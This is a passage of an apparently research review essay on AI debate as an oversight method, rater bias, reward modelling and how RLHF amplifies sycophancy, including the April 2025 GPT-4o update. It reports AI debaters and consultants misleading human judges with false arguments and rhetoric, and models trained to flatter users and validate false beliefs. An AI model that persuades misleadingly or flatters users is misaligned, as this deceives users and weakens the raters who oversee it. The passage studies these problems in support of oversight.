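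The debate result is statistically significant (p = .028), but the comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate judges started with accuracy 10 points lower than the consultancy judges, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was 9 points higher, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and was not clearly better than guessing.

Two other groups read the same kind of debate before a discussion, and their accuracy rose less. One group of 127 people rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, and another of 105 rose from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is a better estimate of debate's effect than the 16-point gain in the main condition, and the evidence for it is stronger, because 58 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 25 switched the other way.

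In the main condition, debate also reduced the influence of prior beliefs. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with a false general belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with a true one, so the gap between them shrank from 42 points to 26. With consultancy, the gap stayed at about 23 points. In the climate experiments, by contrast, more time to think had widened the gap. This contrast is encouraging for debate, but Carro and colleagues warn that the changes within each group are not statistically reliable. Changing one's mind about Concorde also carries no social penalty, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of group loyalty.

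Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a passenger flight or a test flight. Among 89 people, accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the related one. The researchers say this suggests the benefit transfers, partly because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main condition. But the result was not reliably better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correcting for the number of tests), and the true difference between the two conditions could be as much as 15 points. It is still unknown whether hearing a debate about one claim helps a rater judge the next.

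### What an opponent adds

The two experiments used different topics, models and people, but debate differed from consultancy in the same way in both. The next table, calculated from the published figures, shows how often judges corrected a wrong first answer and how often they abandoned a right one. The figures for Carro's debates combine the three groups.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
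|---|---|---|
| Rahman, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro, debate | 35% | 16% |
| Carro, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Fewer people gave up a right answer in debate than in consultancy, because one side always argued for it. Debate did not correct more mistakes. Likewise, reading arguments for both options helped Recchia's participants only on the questions the AI got wrong.

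How much an opponent helps judges depends on how often the AI is wrong. Rahman's consultants argued for the wrong answer about half the time, but a good chatbot is wrong far less often on most topics. Judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and in 37% when the consultant was wrong. At those rates, consultancy would match debate's 70% if the AI were right about 70% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, judges would be right 79% of the time with consultancy and still 70% with debate.

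Even then, a company might prefer debate. People who check AI answers for safety care most about catching wrong ones, and judges caught 70% of those with debate, compared with 37% with consultancy. Judges would also reject more right answers with debate, because a skilled opponent can make any answer look doubtful. To limit this, the company could use debate only for answers it already has some reason to distrust, such as those its raters disagree about.

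The time required supports the same conclusion. Holding one 11-minute session for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT would take about 6,000 hours, and each session would produce one true-or-false verdict rather than a ranking of several answers.

### Votes and group discussion

Companies often collect several ratings of the same answer, so they could ask several people to judge the same debate. Carro and colleagues tested both voting and discussion among judges.

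The researchers sorted 216 people who had already given verdicts into 72 groups of three, matching people who had read the same debate. By simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges in the study.

Most of that gain comes from the debate. Both figures are votes, one before the debate and one after, so we need to compare the votes with individual verdicts to measure what voting adds. People in the three experiments that supplied the voters were right about 59% of the time after a debate. If three such people make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right 63% of the time, almost exactly what the researchers found. Voting probably added about 4 points, and weighting by confidence perhaps a little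 more, though 72 groups are too few to be sure.

By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when judges are wrong more often than right. If each of three judges is right only 40% of the time, their majority will be right 35% of the time. In half of Carro's groups, most members had started with a false general belief. Even after the debate, weighted votes gave the right answer in only 44% of cases in these groups, compared with 86% in the other half. If most of a company's raters share a mistaken belief about masks, collecting more votes from them will make the majority repeat that mistake more consistently.

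Weighting votes by confidence could also go wrong on contested topics. It helped here because confident judges were more often right. In one analysis, accuracy was about 61% across all debate judges and 74% among those whose confidence was at least 75. For political judgments, however, Gawronski and colleagues found that partisan bias was larger where people were more confident, so weighting by confidence might give partisans more influence.

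Talking to other judges did not make people more accurate. After reading a debate and giving a verdict, 127 people joined small online group chats of three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the chat and 62.2% after it. Six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A company that used confidence to decide which verdicts to trust would therefore have been worse off after the discussion.

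We can't learn much from the chats about whether errors spread more easily than truths, because so few people changed their minds. Carro and colleagues had far more data on AI judges, whom they gave true or false beliefs through written instructions. When three copies of the same model discussed a debate, judges in the minority were about three times as likely to change their answer as judges in the majority (25% against 8%). Minority judges with a true general belief gave up the right answer more often (26%) than those with a false one gave up the wrong answer (18%). The pattern reversed in panels of different models with different personas. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%.

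These results are at most a hint about people, because human raters are not copies of one another and nobody instructed them to hold false beliefs. They suggest that a company should collect independent verdicts before any discussion and should not force raters to reach a consensus. However, Carro and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Navajas and others in which brief conversations in small groups improved people's combined estimates. They also cite a 2019 study by Becker and others, which found that social influence made politically biased crowds more accurate and less polarized. Those studies asked people for numbers, which a group can gradually bring closer together, whereas a judge choosing between true and false can only keep her answer or switch.

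### Debaters who win by rhetoric

Debate helps only if the better argument tends to win. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether debaters can win votes by other means. They used four detective stories with known solutions, so their topics were not contested. In one, a high school quarterback disappears the day before a big game. His mother has locked him in the TV room because she thinks football is dangerous. The rival theory is that he staged his disappearance.

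Judges learned the facts of each story only from two AI debaters, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each debater spoke three times. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's later speeches using one of four devices: placing favorable information early to anchor the judge's impression, making the argument longer, adding jargon, or using logical fallacies. They rewrote the true side and the false side equally often, so they could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

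Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The rhetoric moved verdicts toward the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for longer arguments, but none was statistically significant on its own, so we can't say which one works best.

Hasty reading is unlikely to explain the effect. Judges had to wait a minimum time on every speech before moving on, and the researchers excluded people who read faster than 400 words a minute. Judges also earned 50 cents on top of their $4.50 if they named the culprit. So a company can't assume that making its raters wait before submitting a verdict will protect them from rhetoric. But every judge had to wait, so we don't know whether the shift would have been larger without minimum times or smaller with longer ones.

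The 8.6 points may overstate the problem in a real debate. The researchers used six AI models to screen the rewritten debates and kept only those that had moved at least one model toward the rewritten side and none away from it. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or complain about the jargon, as a debate opponent is supposed to do. On the other hand, the researchers chose the devices themselves, and a model trained to win debates might find more effective ones.

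Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side with the rewritten speeches. They chose that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time, so judges who recognized the rewriting seem to have resisted it. However, the researchers asked about this only after the verdict, and people may be quicker to see manipulation in a side they have already rejected.

The order of the speeches may matter more than the rhetoric. Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when his accuser spoke first and 41% when his accuser spoke second. But the order was the same in every version of a given story, so this compares two stories with two others that may have been easier or harder. If the effect is real, researchers can easily remove it by showing half of the judges the speeches in the opposite order, as Carro and colleagues did with their debates.

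On average, Liu's judges were right only slightly more than half the time. They gave no verdict before the debate, because they knew nothing about the case, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate improved their judgment. It shows only that some of their verdicts depended on style.

Rhetoric might be more or less effective on political topics. A rater who already has a view on masks can judge arguments by more than their style, which could protect her. But she may also notice fallacies only in the arguments she dislikes, just as people in the 1984 study found faults mainly in unwelcome research. It might help to ask her whether she would have accepted the same argument from the other side. That question would be easy to add to a debate, but none of the three experiments included it.

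### Longer thinking or better information

A judge in a debate spends more time on a claim than she would alone, and she also gets new facts and objections. None of these experiments separates the effect of the extra time from that of the new information. Rahman's debates and consultancies both took about 11 minutes, so extra time is unlikely to explain the 10-point difference between them. But some of the 7 points that judges gained over a debate could have come from thinking about the claim again. The consultancy results can't rule this out, because the consultant was trying to mislead judges in half of the sessions.

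The experiment lacks a control group of judges who spend the same 11 minutes on the same claim without an adviser and then give a second verdict. A fuller experiment would randomly assign judges to one of four conditions.

| What happens between the first and second verdict | What this condition adds to the one above it |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the judge answers again at once | – |
| 11 minutes alone with the claim | Time to think |
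| 11 minutes with a neutral list of the facts and sources the debaters would use | Information |
| 11 minutes of debate | Opponents who select, attack and defend the evidence |

If judges improved as much alone as they did in a debate, companies could give raters more time instead of paying for debaters. The climate experiments make that result unlikely when people start with false beliefs. If judges improved as much with the neutral list as with the debate, the benefit would come from the information, and a fact sheet could provide it without giving either side a chance to use rhetoric. Argument itself would be shown to help only if judges improved more with the debate than with the list.

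The experiment would need to be larger than the existing ones. To detect a difference as large as the one between 63.2% and 70.1% four times out of five, researchers would need about 730 independent verdicts in each condition, and more if each judge gave several. Rahman and colleagues had 448 sessions per procedure. The experiment would also need both true and false claims that favor each side, and judges whose beliefs lead them to different answers. The researchers could then measure discernment and the threshold for accepting each side's claims, and see whether debate makes judges more accurate, less partisan or both.

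Questions of value have no right answer for the better debater to defend. Carro and colleagues left them out because such questions would need different measures, such as bias and fairness. Researchers could still use the four conditions and check whether raters become more even-handed.

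## How raters' errors reach the trained model

A company trains its model on tens of thousands of ratings, and combining them removes some of the raters' errors but preserves others. Slower judgment has its largest effect, good or bad, when it changes the number of errors that survive.

### From votes to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry rule, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It makes the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between the two answers' rewards:

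P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Training adjusts the rewards until the raters' recorded choices are as probable as possible. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, this means minimizing the sum of −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) over all comparisons. If a share p of raters prefer A, the average loss for the pair is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), where d is the reward gap. The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p, which is zero when σ(d) = p. The best-fitting gap is therefore

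d = log(p / (1 − p)).

If 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the gap between the two answers' reward scores is 1.10, whatever the raters' reasons. But companies rarely collect many votes on the same pair, so the reward model has to learn from patterns across similar pairs.

### Careless raters and leaning panels

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless rater as someone who sometimes flips a coin instead of judging. Suppose raters do this on 40% of comparisons, and 75% of them prefer answer A to answer B when they pay attention. A then wins 65% of the time, and the gap between the answers, measured in log-odds, falls from 1.10 to 0.62. About one label in five differs from what a careful rater would have given, a realistic rate given that the paper reports noise above 20% in many preference datasets. But A still scores higher than B, and more ratings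 make that result more certain.

A shared lean is more harmful. In the invented mask example, A's greater accuracy is worth q = 0.5 on the reward scale to every rater. Answer B gains λ = 1 with group 1, whose members like cloth masks, and loses λ = 1 with group 2, whose members it offends. A's net advantage is therefore q − λ = −0.5 in group 1, where 38% of raters prefer A, and q + λ = 1.5 in group 2, where 82% do.

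If 70% of the panel comes from group 1, A wins 51% of comparisons and the implied gap is 0.04. With equal numbers from each group, A wins 60% and the gap is 0.40. The table shows how deliberation could change these figures.

| | 70/30 panel | 50/50 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgment (q = 0.5, λ = 1) | A wins 51%, gap 0.04 | A wins 60%, gap 0.40 |
| Deliberation makes accuracy count for more (q = 1) | A wins 61%, gap 0.47 | A wins 69%, gap 0.80 |
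| Deliberation strengthens the lean (λ = 1.5) | A wins 45%, gap −0.19 | A wins 57%, gap 0.30 |
| Deliberation does both (q = 1, λ = 1.5) | A wins 54%, gap 0.17 | A wins 65%, gap 0.62 |

A stronger lean makes the gap negative on the 70/30 panel, so training pushes the model toward the less accurate answer. On the 50/50 panel, a stronger lean only weakens the signal.

A balanced panel does not remove errors that both groups share. Suppose everyone also likes B's warm tone, which is worth 0.8. When the 50/50 panel judges quickly, A now wins only 44% of comparisons and the gap is −0.24.

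Working conditions can also lead raters to make the same errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that the effects of stress average out if they push raters in different directions, but not if they push most raters the same way. This is a hypothesis with no data behind it, but the same logic applies to deadlines. If the three-minute limit partly explains why people in Wen's experiment approved most of the trained models' wrong answers, hiring ten times as many people under the same limit would not have helped.

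Common quality checks that measure agreement between raters can also miss shared errors, because raters who make the same mistake agree with one another. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether each rater's own judgments are consistent. This should catch raters who answer at random, but it would miss partisans who consistently favor their own side.

### How training magnifies small gaps

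The company then trains the chatbot to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behavior. In Halpern and colleagues' ideal case, this multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by e^(βd), where β measures how strongly the training favors higher rewards. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 10, a gap of d = 0.04 raises A's share to 59%, while a gap of −0.19 lowers it to 13%. A panel that split 45 to 55 would therefore produce a chatbot that gives the worse answer 87% of the time.

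Many developers also replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. With a large panel, a small shift in the raters' lean, such as from 51% for A to 45%, can then change the label from unanimous support for A to unanimous support for B.

When there are more than two answers, the fitted rewards rank them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of the vote against the alternatives. This rule favors answers that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate, and critics say this gives bland answers an advantage. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) points out that Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. For example, a partisan could rank a good balanced answer last to help the answer that takes her side.

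### Why training can increase agreement with users

Sharma and colleagues found that human preference data can favor answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze when training on such data makes a model more sycophantic. They consider questions in which the user reveals a false belief, and compare answers that agree with the user to answers that correct the mistake. When training optimizes only weakly for reward, the model becomes more sycophantic if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When it optimizes strongly, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough.

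These rewards depend on the average of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is an agreeing answer's share of the votes against a correcting one. Suppose ten agreeing answers each compete with the same correction. Nine each win 60% of the votes, and the tenth, which contains a blatant error, wins 1%. The average is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so gentle training favors the correction even though agreeing answers won nine of the ten contests. Raters who almost always catch the worst errors can therefore offset a mild preference for agreement, which is a reason to give them enough time to do so.

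Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions with a user's mistaken suggestion or objection added. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the user on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and reduced it on the others.

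Most of these questions tested general knowledge, and the experiment didn't trace the rewards back to particular raters' errors. But the analysis explains how a reward model can learn to favor agreement even when its training data covers both sides of an issue equally.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone with a false belief will tend to favor an answer that agrees with it. They have not tested this, but chatbot users give companies this kind of feedback whenever they press a thumbs-up button.

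### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

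The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this change and others together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each new model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong. It has since committed to blocking releases over such doubts, even when the measurements look good.

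The episode fits the idea that people notice problems on reflection that they miss when approving a reply quickly, but it is weak evidence that time made the difference. The testers were also more experienced than the users, and they judged the model's overall behavior rather than single replies to their own messages. Some testers were concerned about the tone, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked it before release.

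Other companies have tried similar signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million examples from Meta's chatbot to predict when a user would react to a reply with "Love". The model became biased against safety, and the researchers' attempt to filter out the examples responsible helped only marginally.

### Balancing the panel

In the mask example, changing the panel from 70/30 to 50/50 raises the gap from 0.04 to 0.40, nearly as much as deliberation that doubles the weight of accuracy. A company that can't recruit more people from group 2 could instead give more weight to the ratings it already has from that group. This would produce the same gap, but the result would be about as precise as one from 16% fewer ratings.

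Some evidence suggests that existing methods serve certain groups badly. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly on controversial topics, and that prompting the models to take a group's perspective did not fully fix this. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared training a model on groups' averaged preferences with other ways of combining those preferences. On a ranking task, averaging scored between 0.83 and 0.89 on a fairness index, and the best alternative reached 0.95. Neither result shows how much a company would gain by recruiting a different panel.

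The company must also decide which trait to balance among its raters. PARETO showed that party poorly predicts people's views on particular issues. Balancing by belief can reduce accuracy when one side is mistaken about the facts. In the first climate experiment, deliberation lowered average agreement with the mistaken arguments because only a small minority of participants denied human-caused climate change. With equal numbers from both sides, deliberation would raise it by about 2.5 points.

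### Rewarding approval across groups

Bridging methods look for answers that appeal to people with different views. The best-known example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write short notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Its algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and gives a note a higher score when raters who usually disagree agree that it is helpful.

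In the mask example, the gap in A's favor is −0.5 for group 1 and 1.5 for group 2. A method that estimated each group's gap separately and averaged them would get 0.5, the value of A's accuracy, regardless of how many raters came from each group. But if both groups also favored B by 0.8 because of its tone, the average would be −0.3. Bridging can therefore remove a bias that pushes the groups in opposite directions, but not an error they share.

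Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested whether an AI system could write notes that appeal to both sides. Over three months, their system posted 1,614 notes on X, and they compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X users gave the notes 108,169 ratings and could see which notes an AI had written.

On average, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all found the AI notes helpful more often. After adjusting for differences among notes and raters, the advantage was about 10 points on a 100-point scale for neutral and left-leaning raters, but about 1 point for right-leaning raters. It was also smaller for raters with more extreme views in either direction.

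Only 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes met the standard for public display. The AI notes were at a disadvantage because they usually appeared later and so collected fewer ratings. A company that trained only on answers with broad approval might similarly have to discard most of its data on contested topics.

Li and Bakker measured whether people with different viewpoints approved of the notes, not whether the notes were true. The AI notes cited somewhat more reliable sources, according to outside ratings of the websites. The researchers also didn't train a model on the scores. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes this, using a reward model that predicts how different types of users would rate a note and combines the predictions into a bridging score.

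### Asking what others would say

Raters might also be less partisan if the company asked them to predict other people's judgments. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, tested this in two experiments with 1,590 Democrats and Republicans. Participants read statements on topics such as abortion and gun control and rated, from 0 to 1, how clearly each counted as an argument under a given definition. They then estimated the average rating from a group with equal numbers from each party.

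In the larger experiment, asking people to guess how others would answer reduced the gap between the typical Democrat and the typical Republican from 0.15 to 0.02 for arguments that favored Democratic positions, and from 0.14 to 0.01 for those that favored Republican ones. But people in both parties exaggerated how biased others would be. The true average for the Democratic arguments was about 0.67, while the average guess was 0.59 among Democrats and 0.56 among Republicans.

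Guesses can still be useful when a company has few raters, because they vary less than people's own judgments. With fewer than 19 raters per statement, averaging the guesses came closer to the true average than averaging the judgments. With more raters, the differences among individual judgments cancelled out, and averaging the judgments was more accurate. The method could help companies, which often collect one to five ratings per item, but Jakobsen and colleagues did not train a model on the guesses. Even an accurate guess would only match what people think, which may be wrong on a factual question.

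### Discounting suspect comparisons

A company could instead keep its raters' answers and give less weight to the ones that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had an AI judge estimate how likely each preferred answer was to reflect a cognitive bias. They changed the Bradley-Terry rule to P = σ(w(r_A − r_B)), where w falls toward 0 as the suspected bias rises, so the most suspect comparisons have little effect on the rewards.

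They tested this on questions designed to trigger errors such as anchoring, using simulated ratings in which the biased answer won three times out of four. Before training, their model answered 42.4% of the questions in the larger dataset correctly. It answered 1.8% correctly after training with equal weights and 67.6% after training with the adjusted weights.

The gain depended on whether the judge could recognize the bias. Compared with equal weights, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, and by at most 1 point where it was right less than 55% of the time.

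Political ratings would be a harder test, because the judge would have to decide whose preference was biased. On the 70/30 panel in the mask example, halving the weight of each vote for B raises the gap from 0.04 to 0.73, which is more than A's accuracy is worth. If the judge mistakenly halved the votes for A instead, the gap would fall to −0.65. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

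Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty would keep training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start, while changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible. They have not tested the proposal, but they cite a 2024 study in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The company would still need a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false, so the penalty would not work for questions of value.
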